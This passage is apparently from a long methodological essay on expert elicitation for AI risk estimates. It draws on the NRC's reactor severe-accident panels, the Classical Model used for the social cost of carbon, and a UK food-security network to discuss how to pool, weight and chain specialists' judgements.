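Two of these panels helped estimate whether the containment building would burst, which depends on how much pressure the accident creates and how much the building can withstand. Specialists in molten cores estimated the pressure, structural engineers estimated the building's strength, and the model compared the two. For the Zion plant near Chicago, three structural experts thought the building would fail between 108 and 180 pounds per square inch, although its designers had specified only 47. Neither panel had to know the other's field. But every panel consisted of engineers and physical scientists, who share far more methods and vocabulary than economists and machine-learning researchers do.

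Each panel had three to ten members. The NRC chose them for recognised expertise, shown, for example, by publications in refereed journals, and drew them from industry, universities, and its own staff and contractors to balance perspectives.

Gorham, Breeding and colleagues (1993) explain in *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* that the panel on radioactive releases lacked the resources to estimate every factor, so project staff estimated the less important ones. Project staff also served as the panel for some other important issues, according to Sandia National Laboratories, which did much of the project's work.

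### From the first meeting to the pooled answer

Specialists in decision analysis first trained the experts to estimate probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions with known answers. These questions were only for training, whereas the social cost of carbon study in the next section uses test questions to set weights.

At the first full meeting, researchers and plant representatives presented evidence, often for several days. The experts then had one to four months to prepare. They could run calculations, look for more data and split their issue further. The staff suggested how to split each issue, but the experts didn't have to follow the suggestion. For example, all three experts on pump seals used the same event tree for a leak in one pump, and one of them drew another tree for all three pumps together.

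Gorham and colleagues describe how the panel on radioactive releases revised the proposed split. For material that leaves the fuel while it is still in the vessel, the formula was

share released = (share that leaves the fuel × share of that which leaves the vessel × share of that which leaves the building) ÷ reduction from sprays and similar systems

The panel also decided what each share depended on. Its members agreed that pressure in the cooling system affects how much material leaves the vessel but not how much leaves the fuel. In a chain about AI, a panel of economists would similarly decide which properties of an AI system affect adoption before the machine-learning panel describes the system to them.

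While preparing, some panels received briefings on other panels' results. This partly addresses Murray's objection to routing, which is that a panel estimating the number of attackers has to know how likely an attack is to succeed.

At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to each other. Unlike in a Delphi study, they did not share their estimates, because the organisers feared that people would shift their estimates towards the group's without noticing. Each expert then gave their estimates privately to two staff members, one trained in elicitation and one familiar with the subject, and later checked the written record.

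The staff pooled the answers with equal weights. The NRC gives one reason, that many studies had found this simple method to perform best.

### Carrying the answers through to the total

The NRC combined the pooled distributions by Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation. For 200 runs, this method divides each distribution into 200 slices of equal probability and takes one value from each, so even a modest number of runs covers the extremes. Each run uses one value for each uncertain quantity and produces one risk estimate. The NRC made 150 runs for Zion, 250 for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi and 200 for each of the other three. It reported the mean, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

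The range leaves out some sources of uncertainty. The schedule left no time to analyse uncertainty about the harm from a given release, apart from the effect of the weather, so every run used the same figures for this last stage. In its main calculation, the NRC also assumed that 99.5% of people within ten miles would evacuate, though it tried several other assumptions.

### One issue, from question to final risk

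At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a steel shell lined the chamber around the reactor vessel. If the core melted through the bottom of the vessel, the debris might flow out through a doorway, cross the concrete floor and melt the shell. Radioactive material could then escape within hours.

The NRC gave this issue to six people, from two national laboratories, two universities, an engineering firm and the electricity industry's research institute. They estimated the probability that the shell would fail in each of 48 cases, one for every combination of five conditions: the flow rate of the debris (high, medium or low), the pressure in the vessel, the amount of unoxidised metal and the temperature of the debris (each high or low), and whether water covered the floor. The NRC didn't ask them how likely the core was to melt or what state the debris would be in. Other parts of the model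 determined how likely each case was.

An organiser could give economists the machine-learning premise in the same way, but the number of estimates grows quickly as conditions are added. The six experts gave 288 distributions for this one issue, and each further yes-or-no condition would have doubled that number. Five yes-or-no conditions on an AI system, such as whether it is reliable or whether its developer is liable for mistakes, would require 32 adoption estimates from every economist. At Peach Bottom, only the water made much difference when flow was low or medium, and the NRC found that five groups could represent all 48 cases without much error. An organiser could run a short trial round to find the conditions that matter before the full panel starts.

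The experts agreed on the temperature at which the shell would fail but on little else. In one case with a dry floor, three experts gave a probability of 1 that the shell would fail and three gave 0. With water on the floor, one of those who had given 1 switched to 0.

| Way of pooling | Dry floor (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | Wet floor (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.33 |
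| Median | 0.50 | 0 |
| Logarithmic pool | undefined | undefined |

The NRC used the linear pool. One person changed their mind, which would have lowered the median from 0.5 to 0. The logarithmic pool can't combine these answers, because probabilities of 0 and 1 have log-odds of minus and plus infinity, which can't be averaged.

Across all 48 cases, the averages ran from 0.33 to 0.87. The NRC warns that these averages can mislead. A reader who sees 0.5 may think the specialists were unsure, when most of them were certain but disagreed with each other. Some thought the flow of the debris depended mainly on how runny the mixture was, and others on how fast it lost heat.

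The simulation's results still reflected the disagreement. The analysts reasoned that the shell either fails or holds under given conditions, so when the pooled probability of failure was 0.3, they had the shell fail in 30% of the runs and hold in the rest. Using 0.3 in every run would have given about the same mean risk but hidden how far apart the possible answers were.

The next table combines the pooled answers with the frequency of core damage at Peach Bottom from faults within the plant.

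| Type of accident | Core damage per million years | Probability of melting through | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Other disturbances | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Loss of all electric power | 2.08 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Failure to shut down the reaction | 1.93 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Total | 4.34 | – | 1.83 |

So about 42% of core-damage accidents would melt a hole in the shell, which is just under two such accidents per million years of operation. Multiplying averages like this ignores any covariance between the two columns. Accidents that melt the shell accounted for about 70% of the estimated risk of cancer deaths and 60% of the risk of early deaths. The probability that the containment would fail early, given core damage, was 0.56. It would have been 0.20 if the panel had agreed that the shell could not melt.

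A small panel could have missed the disagreement. If the NRC had picked three of the six experts at random, there would have been a 2 in 20 (10%) chance that all three agreed on the dry-floor case, and the panel's organiser would then have reported certainty in one direction or the other.

### What reviewers criticised, and what the study cost

The NRC published a first draft in February 1987 and received 55 sets of comments, about 800 pages, and reports from three review committees. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (1991) write in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* that peer reviewers strongly criticised the first round of expert judgements, which came mainly from in-house experts and members of the project team. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, trace the later method to criticism that the study needed principles for collecting and using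 expert opinion.

For the second round, the project recruited about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who gave about 1,000 probability distributions in total. It also introduced the training, the private sessions and the written records. Keeney and von Winterfeldt report that reviewers received this round much better. The project changed so many things at once that nobody can say which changes improved the reception. The better reception also doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, since severe accidents are too rare to check them.

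The second draft appeared in June 1989, and a new committee spent about a year reviewing it. According to the NRC, this committee and two other review groups asked for some changes but recommended publication without extensive reanalysis. The American Nuclear Society's reviewers considered the first draft obsolete. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety warned that only people who thoroughly understood the limitations should use the results.

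The study took almost four years from first draft to final report, and teams from five research organisations worked alongside the outside experts. Karger's survey required far less of its experts, while Murray's cyber-risk models required something closer to what the NRC asked of its panels.

### An integrator in place of a formula

Estimates of earthquake risk showed a weakness in pooling expert judgement by formula. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute had each conducted a large study of how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Both studies used formal methods to collect expert judgement, but their average results differed significantly, according to later NRC guidance. In 1990, the NRC considered both methods sound and reported its earthquake results separately for each.

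It then joined the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute in setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). After four years of deliberation, the seven-member committee published *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). Its most important conclusion was that such studies differ because of procedure rather than technical disagreements. If that is right, two teams that sent the same AI questions to equally good specialists could still get different totals because they ran their panels differently.

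SSHAC had an integrator, a person or small team, combine the judgements into a distribution meant to represent what the informed technical community thinks. The integrator is responsible for the result and must defend it. In the simpler version, the integrator reviews the evidence and consults experts as needed. For the most disputed questions, the integrator also leads a panel, has its members challenge each other's models, and asks them to assess the full range of views in the field instead of promoting their own.

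The committee gives an example of how equal weights can fail to represent the field. If one member of a panel of five holds a view that hardly anyone else in the field shares, the right weight for that person might be 1/100 instead of 1/5. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 10,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 100. Equal weights give about 1 in 480, 96% of which comes from the fifth expert's estimate. If the fifth expert's weight is 1/100, the result is about 1 in 5,000.

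The same objection applies to the NRC's reactor panels. The NRC argued that a panel's pooled answer would reflect the views of all qualified experts if the panel was representative of them, but it had chosen members to balance their perspectives. A balanced panel deliberately includes minority views, which gives them more weight than they have in the field. The even split over the Peach Bottom shell may partly reflect whom the NRC invited.

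But the share of a field that holds a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. A lone expert may have noticed something the others missed, and an integrator who aims to represent the community will give that person little weight until the others agree. Equal weights also let anyone repeat the calculation and prevent an organiser from adjusting them after seeing the answers. An integrator can listen to the arguments and spot an expert who has misread the question, but another integrator might judge differently and reach a different answer.

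Cost is another obstacle. SSHAC defined four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the last. According to a review published by the National Academies, the full procedure would probably be so expensive that almost nobody would use it for anything but major critical facilities.

For AI risk, it is hard to say whose views an integrator should represent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI specialists disagreed widely with the superforecasters and with each other. An integrator who counted only safety researchers as the informed community would produce a very different distribution from one who included all machine-learning researchers. The method works better for a narrower factor, such as what AI systems will be able to do in three years, because the relevant community is easier to identify.

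### Which of the conditions for routing AI risk meets

The NRC's panels worked from an agreed model of real reactors, so people who disagreed about whether the shell would melt still agreed on where the doorway was. Experts could change how their own issue was split because the rest of the model stayed fixed. AI risk has no such model. Carlsmith, Baum and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament each split the question differently, and some of Carlsmith's reviewers disputed what his premises meant.

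The experts also had physics to work from, including experiments and detailed computer simulations. That didn't prevent the three-three split, but it meant further research could settle some disputes. Pilch, Allen and Klamerus (1996) studied another uncertain process, in which molten core sprays out under pressure and heats the containment building. Their *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* treated the issue as resolved for a plant if the chance of containment failure was below 0.1. Machine-learning specialists have similar evidence about capabilities from benchmarks and past trends, but nobody can run an experiment on whether governments would regain control after a trillion dollars of AI damage.

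The reactor study offers little help with human behaviour. The NRC says the study's limitations include some kinds of operator error, differences in how seriously companies take safety, and sabotage. The equivalents in a chain about AI are careless developers, competitive pressure and misuse, which are central to the premises on which Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters differed most. The study is therefore good evidence that technical specialists can divide a technical problem between them, but it did not test a chain in which engineers estimate some steps and economists estimate later ones.

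Time and funding are easier to supply. An organiser who could pay 40 specialists for a few months could copy most of the NRC's procedure, but finding people who know both AI and the other field would still be difficult.

The NRC could also use the number, because it had a limit to compare it with. Under its safety goals, the chance of an early death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the ordinary risk of accidental death. Even so, the NRC did not treat the study as a sufficient basis for decisions about individual plants. The European Union's Code of Practice creates some demand for estimates of AI risk, but a developer can satisfy a request for an estimate with much less work than a regulator needs to test whether a plant meets a numerical limit.

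## The social cost of carbon, with economists weighted by test questions

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US government has used it for more than a decade in writing rules on vehicle fuel economy and power plants, and its interim figure in 2021 was $51. Calculating it requires forecasts of population, economic growth, emissions, warming and the cost of warming over two or three centuries, and no single profession can supply them all. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, divided the work among several groups. It tested its economists on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who did well, whereas the NRC had counted every member of a reactor panel equally.

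### Separate panels for population, growth and emissions

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes an estimate with four modules, a structure the National Academies recommended in 2017.

1. The socioeconomic module forecasts population, output per person and emissions.
2. The climate module turns emissions into warming.
3. The damages module turns warming into economic losses, for example to health, farming and coastal property.
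4. The discounting module converts future losses into a present value.

A computer runs the whole chain twice, once as a baseline and once with a small extra pulse of emissions. The difference in damages, divided by the tonnes in the pulse, is the social cost of carbon. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer repeats this thousands of times.

Three groups of specialists worked on the socioeconomic module. Nine demographers reviewed a statistical projection of population to 2300 and found its range too narrow. They thought the average number of children per woman worldwide could plausibly fall to 1.2, below the model's lower bound of 1.66, so the team widened the range. Ten economists forecast growth, and ten specialists in energy and climate policy forecast emissions.

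Members of the emissions panel gave a range for emissions at each of five levels of economic growth, so they didn't have to forecast growth themselves. In each run, the computer draws a growth path and then finds the emissions that go with it. Some members also wanted to give separate answers for high and low population, but the design didn't allow this, so they widened their ranges instead.

The growth panel had more trouble with its premise, which was that the economists would leave out the effects of climate change because the damages module would subtract those later. But climate change was the reason they gave most often for their lowest growth forecasts. Only two of the ten adjusted their figures, and several said they couldn't separate climate from everything else that might hold growth back. The adjustments were mostly small, but the estimate probably still counts some climate damage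 twice. In an AI risk estimate, an economist forecasting adoption would cause the same double counting by allowing for the chance that AI never arrives.

The project later combined all the modules into a single open-source model. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and Prest, 2022) used this model and reported higher values than the government was using.

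### Ten economists and eleven test questions

The ten economists on the growth panel were nominees of their peers. They included Robert Gordon, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu, the sceptic about AI's effect on productivity. Each took part in a video interview of about two hours in 2019 or 2020. They began with four practice questions and then saw the answers, which was meant to alert them to overconfidence. Next came eleven test questions, which they had to answer without looking anything up:

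- average growth from 1980 to 2017 in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa (three questions);
- how much growth in each of those places varied from year to year (three);
- the average error of the Congressional Budget Office's five-year forecasts of American growth (one);
- the cost of starting a business in low-income and in high-income countries (two);
- the number of days it takes to enforce a contract in each of those groups (two).

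For every question, the economists gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. They judged that the true value had a 5% chance of being below the first, an equal chance of being above or below the second (the median), and a 5% chance of being above the third. They then forecast output per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

Ideally, a test question covers the same subject as the real question and asks for a prediction that can soon be checked. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call past facts from a neighbouring subject a last resort. By that standard, a question about growth in China is a passable test for someone forecasting growth in rich countries, but one about contract enforcement is a weak test. Only the question about the Congressional Budget Office concerns growth in a rich country.

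### How the Classical Model scores an expert

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on the growth survey, proposed this way of scoring experts in 1988 with two colleagues. It is called the Classical Model, after classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to check against data. Colson and Cooke list uses in fields from volcanology to investment banking in *Expert Elicitation* (2018).

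An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert's ranges are right, the truth falls into those bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The organiser counts how often it fell into each bin and measures the misfit:

misfit = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

Here M is the number of test questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in each bin, and an empty bin adds nothing. The accuracy score is the p-value of this misfit, meaning the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. Organisers calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

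Suppose Expert A answers ten questions, and the true answers fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 times into the four bins. The misfit is

20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.1

which gives a score of 0.55. For Expert B, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers lie outside ranges that should have contained nine. The misfit is

20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] = 15.0

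and the score is 0.002. The table adds three other patterns.

| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would need half a true answer in each outer bin. The expert in the fourth row scores badly, even though every range contained the true answer, because nine of the ten medians were too high.

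Very wide ranges are an easy way to avoid misses, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's ranges with an even spread of probability over an interval that covers everyone's answers. Suppose the question asks for a percentage, the interval runs from 0 to 100, and an expert answers 5, 15 and 25. The four bins then cover 5%, 10%, 10% and 75% of the interval, and the score is

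0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.75) = 1.22

Someone who answers 5, 25 and 45 gives a range twice as wide and scores half as much, 0.61. The organiser averages this score over all the test questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. Accuracy usually matters more, because it often varies by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information varies by a factor of about three. Even if Expert B's ranges were narrow enough to earn three times Expert A's information score, A would still have about a hundred times B's weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, B's weight would be zero.

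The cut-off also discourages experts from gaming the score. Cooke proved that with some cut-off above zero, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe. The proof doesn't determine the cut-off, so the organiser has to choose it.

The last step is a linear pool, which uses the weights to average the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can give absurd results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while a linear pool keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

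### The economists' scores and their forecasts

One economist opted out of the test and was included only in the equal-weight version. The table shows how Rennert and colleagues scored the other nine.

| Economist | Accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.327 | 1.13 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.83 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.215 | 1.09 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.66 | 8% |
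| 7 | 0.154 | 0.29 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Pool with these weights | 0.49 | 0.46 | – |
| Pool with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.27 | – |

The team used a cut-off of 0.05, which excluded three economists. This made little difference, because those three would otherwise have shared less than 2% of the weight. A common alternative is to choose the cut-off that gives the pool the best score, which here would have given economist 1 all the weight. The team decided against this because losing that one person would have changed the forecast about as much as the economists differed from each other.

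Equal weights gave higher median growth than performance weights for all four dates, but the gap shrank over time, almost to zero by 2300. Both versions gave lower medians and narrower ranges than a statistical model based on growth since 1900. The combined forecast gave a 98% chance that average growth to 2300 would be between −0.6% and 4.4% a year.

Rennert and colleagues think the weights made less difference than usual because of the panel's quality. Six of the nine economists scored above 0.05, while three quarters of the 530 experts in earlier studies scored below it. The emissions panel was more uneven, and four of its ten members received 90% of the weight. Its equal-weight pool still had a slightly higher accuracy score than its performance-weighted one (0.64 against 0.62), but wider ranges.

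The team made two other decisions about weights without using the test questions. One was to blend the economists' forecast with the statistical model, raising the economists' share steadily from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200. Their share was 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100. This followed the National Academies' advice to rely more on experts over longer periods, when past data are a poorer guide. But it also gives the economists the most influence in the years for which a test on the recent past is the weakest evidence of their accuracy.

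The team also dropped one economist's forecasts because they included events that would end global civilisation. It considered such events outside the survey's scope, and including them had stretched the combined range towards extreme values. That is defensible for a carbon price, but the same rule would exclude the outcome that an AI risk estimate is supposed to measure. An organiser should decide which outcomes are in scope before seeing anyone's answers.

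### How much performance weights add

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies that had used the Classical Model since 2006. The studies involved 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. For each test question, the team compared several single-number predictions with the simplest one, a plain average of the experts' medians. The journal version, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), gives different figures.

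| Prediction | Improvement, 2019 | Improvement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 58% | 65% |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 43% | – |
| Median of the equal-weight pool | 29% | 46% |

The plain average's error was 58% larger than the performance-weighted pool's, or 1.58 times as large. The performance-weighted pool's error was therefore 37% smaller than the plain average's, not 58% smaller. By the same arithmetic, the equal-weight pool's error was 22% smaller than the plain average's.

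Much of the improvement therefore comes from pooling whole distributions, which needs no test questions. Weighting the pool by performance instead of equally cuts the error by a further 18% on the 2019 figures and about 12% on the 2020 figures. These reductions may be overstated, because the comparison appears to use the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to judge them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for judging them, and researchers average the results over all 45. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). In the larger set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42. Results this one-sided would be very unlikely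 if the methods were equally good.

Performance weights did better in these tests because they gave narrower ranges, not because the ranges were better calibrated. In the 49 studies, their average accuracy score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 studies, their information score was about twice as high. Performance weights come out ahead when the two scores are multiplied, but an organiser might not want to trade accuracy for narrower ranges, because a range that is too narrow could be worse than one that is too wide when estimating the chance of a disaster.

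The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not the weights in any particular study.

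### Clemen's criticism and the replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether the method encourages experts to report honestly on each question, and how well it predicts answers it hasn't used. Cooke's proof answers only part of the question about honesty, because it covers an expert's whole set of answers in the long run, not each answer separately.

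To test the predictions, Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the set to 40.

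Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get the same weight, and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If the organiser removes one result of tails, the expert who said 80% gets four times the weight of the other. The pooled chance of tails falls to 32% (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and the organiser then tests the pool on the removed result, which was tails. Removing a result of heads has the same effect in reverse, so the pool does badly every time.

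The example proves that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough in real panels to explain Lin and Cheng's result. Colson and Cooke also found that some of Lin and Cheng's numbers differ widely from those of the standard software. In the largest test, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, rather than relying on removing single questions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, but those predictions overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests. Cooke devised the method and has co-written much of the evidence for it, so tests by other groups are especially valuable.

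Another reply is that the experts in these studies differed in ways that luck can't explain. If the differences in score were only luck, shuffling the answers at random among the members of a panel would produce equally large differences. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers in each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than those of 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such cases.

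The same check gives less support to the growth panel's weights. About 64% of the panel's shuffled versions had a best accuracy score at least as high as economist 1's 0.706. The economists clearly differed in the width of their ranges, but the check gives little reason to think economist 1 was more accurate than economist 2 or 6.

### When unequal weights beat equal ones

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes the dispute over performance weights as heated. Opponents argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure. Whether they are right in a given case depends on how much better one expert is than another and how reliably the organiser can tell which is better.

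Suppose two experts estimate the same number and their errors are independent. The better expert's squared error averages a, and the other's averages b. The organiser gives a weight of ½ + d to the person who seems better and ½ − d to the other, and has picked correctly with probability p. The expected squared error of the weighted average is

(a + b)/4 − (2p − 1) × d × (b − a) + d² × (a + b)

The first term is the error with equal weights. The middle term is the expected gain from favouring the expert who seems better. The last term is the cost of moving away from an even average, in which two people's errors cancel out more. Unequal weights therefore help only if

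d < (2p − 1) × (b − a)/(a + b)

The table applies this to experts whose typical errors are 10 and 20 percentage points, so a is 100 and b is 400.

| Weights | Typical error if the pick is right | Typical error if it is wrong | Confidence needed to beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 11.2 | 11.2 | – |
| 67 : 33 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 64% |
| 80 : 20 | 8.9 | 16.1 | 75% |
| 100 : 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 92% |

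Even when one of two experts is twice as accurate as the other, an organiser who gives 80% of the weight to the one they think is better must be right at least three times in four to match a plain average. If the experts' typical errors were 10 and 12 points, the best possible weights would reduce the plain average's error by less than 2%, and it would be much harder to tell which expert was better. This helps to explain why plain averages often beat more elaborate methods.

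Ten or eleven test questions don't give much confidence in an expert's score. In the table of scores, moving one true answer from an inner bin to an outer one lowers the accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.31, which would cut that expert's weight relative to everyone else's by more than half. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences. They describe two experts whose answers to ten questions were identical, except that one had four medians that were exactly right. That expert got the lower score, 0.39 instead of 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the bin below the median. They see a score below 0.05 as a sign of poor calibration, but they don't consider a score of 0.4 worse than one of 0.8. By that reasoning, an organiser could drop the experts who score below 0.05 and give the rest equal weights.

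Unequal weights are more useful when experts share errors. If the two experts have read the same articles and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cancels less of the error, and the confidence needed for weights of 80 to 20 falls from 75% to 65%.

The formula applies to single best guesses, but the case for performance weights is stronger for ranges. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do as well for best guesses but think performance weights are better at measuring uncertainty. Both sides have reason not to substitute reputation for testing. Cooke wrote in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, that forecasting skill doesn't correlate with citations or status, which agrees with what Burgman and colleagues found in their workshops.

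### Test questions for an AI risk estimate

Test questions about AI capabilities and adoption are easy to write. An organiser can ask machine-learning researchers for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the best score on ten benchmarks in six months, or of the price of running a given model. The organiser can ask economists for the same percentiles of the share of firms that will report using AI in the next government survey.

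When a study spans several disciplines, Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels with their own test questions, if the organiser can afford them. This suits routing well, because a machine-learning researcher's weight on capabilities would depend only on test questions about capabilities, and nobody would have to compare that score with an economist's. Hanea and Nane also recommend at least 15 test questions for a study with up to 35 real ones. The growth panel answered somewhat fewer than 15.

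The Classical Model works with quantities, but the factors in a risk chain are usually yes-or-no events. Scoring probabilities of such events takes many more test questions, and few studies have tried it. The organiser can often turn an event into a quantity. For example, the organiser could ask what share of large firms will hand their computer work to AI within five years, rather than whether most of them will. The pooled distribution then gives the probability that the share exceeds half.

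AI benchmarks also tend to move together, but the accuracy score assumes that the test questions are independent. Suppose the true scores on ten benchmarks all exceed an expert's 95th percentile. The formula then gives an accuracy score of less than one in a trillion. But if a single advance in training raised all ten, the expert has in effect missed only once, and even a perfectly calibrated person's 90% range misses one time in ten. The general progress of language models surprised the AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in this way. Including questions on prices, investment and research output would make the test less dependent on a single surprise.

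Good scores on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A chain of conditional probabilities requires both skills, so some test questions should be conditional, such as how many firms will use AI if its price falls by half. The organiser can score only the questions whose condition comes true.

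Experts' judgement about loss of control is much harder to test. An organiser could ask how many incidents of AI systems disobeying their operators will appear in next year's reports, but being right about small incidents is weak evidence that an expert can judge whether people could regain control after a large one. Colson and Cooke note that experts may have no predictive skill when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. They also say that no expert panel should be asked how a god would behave, because the field has no relevant measurements. Questions about an AI system far more capable than people may have nearly the same problem.

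Beard and colleagues doubted whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term questions, and this concern also applies to every panel. The growth panel is an extreme case, since its test questions covered 1980 to 2018 and its forecasts run to 2300.

The formula for two experts suggests how to allow for this. The best value of d is half the limit given above:

d = ½ × (2p − 1) × (b − a)/(a + b)

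Suppose the two experts again have typical errors of 10 and 20 points. If a test makes the organiser 90% sure which of them is better at forecasting next year's benchmarks, the best weights for that question are 74% for that expert and 26% for the other. If the organiser is only 60% sure that the same expert is better at forecasting AI capabilities in 2040, the best weights are 56% and 44%. No test can show which expert is better at forecasting loss of control, so the organiser is 50% sure of each and the best weights are equal.

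## UK food security and the conditions for joining separate panels' answers

Good weights improve each panel's answer, but multiplying two sound answers can still give a wrong result, because whatever makes one factor high may also make the other high. The statisticians Jim Smith, Martine Barons and Manuele Leonelli worked out when multiplying is safe while designing a system to help British councils reduce food poverty, a problem that no single profession can forecast.

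### Nine panels and one network

A household is food secure if its members can always get enough safe and nutritious food. In a 2018 survey, 10% of people in the UK lived in households with low or very low food security. To judge whether a policy would help, a council needs forecasts of harvests, prices, wages and benefits. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) argue in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* against building one giant model of all this, because nobody could vouch for every number in it and it would soon be out of date as each field revised its part.

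*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of smaller models with different owners, covering 16 variables and nine panels. The weather panel sends its forecasts to the food supply panel, which sends its own forecasts to the food costs panel. The economy panel informs the panels on oil prices, the cost of living, and income from work and benefits. The income panel also uses input from demographers. Another panel combines income with the cost of living to forecast what households have left. Food costs and household income then determine the outcomes that matter to the council, such as health and education.

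The structure is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of its direct causes, and the rule for the whole is

P(all the variables) = product of P(each variable given its direct causes)

This is the multiplication rule again, with each panel supplying some of the terms. A panel can use any model it likes and update it without asking the others, but it passes on only what the rest of the network needs. For example, the food production panel might model every farm but report only the total that reaches the market. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith, 2017) shows that a mean, a variance and a few similar summaries are often enough to compare policies.

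The system is only partly built. By 2015 the team was working with Warwickshire County Council, whose officers had chosen health, education, social unrest and cost as the outcomes to compare. The team had prototype models for about 40% of the food categories. The 2020 version is a proof of concept. Barons and colleagues filled in plausible models for the nine panels themselves, using public data from 2008 to 2018, and left out social unrest for lack of data. Their work shows how the parts fit together, but it doesn't test whether nine real groups of specialists could run the system. The NRC's reactor study is better evidence on that question.

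### When a centre can adopt the panels' answers

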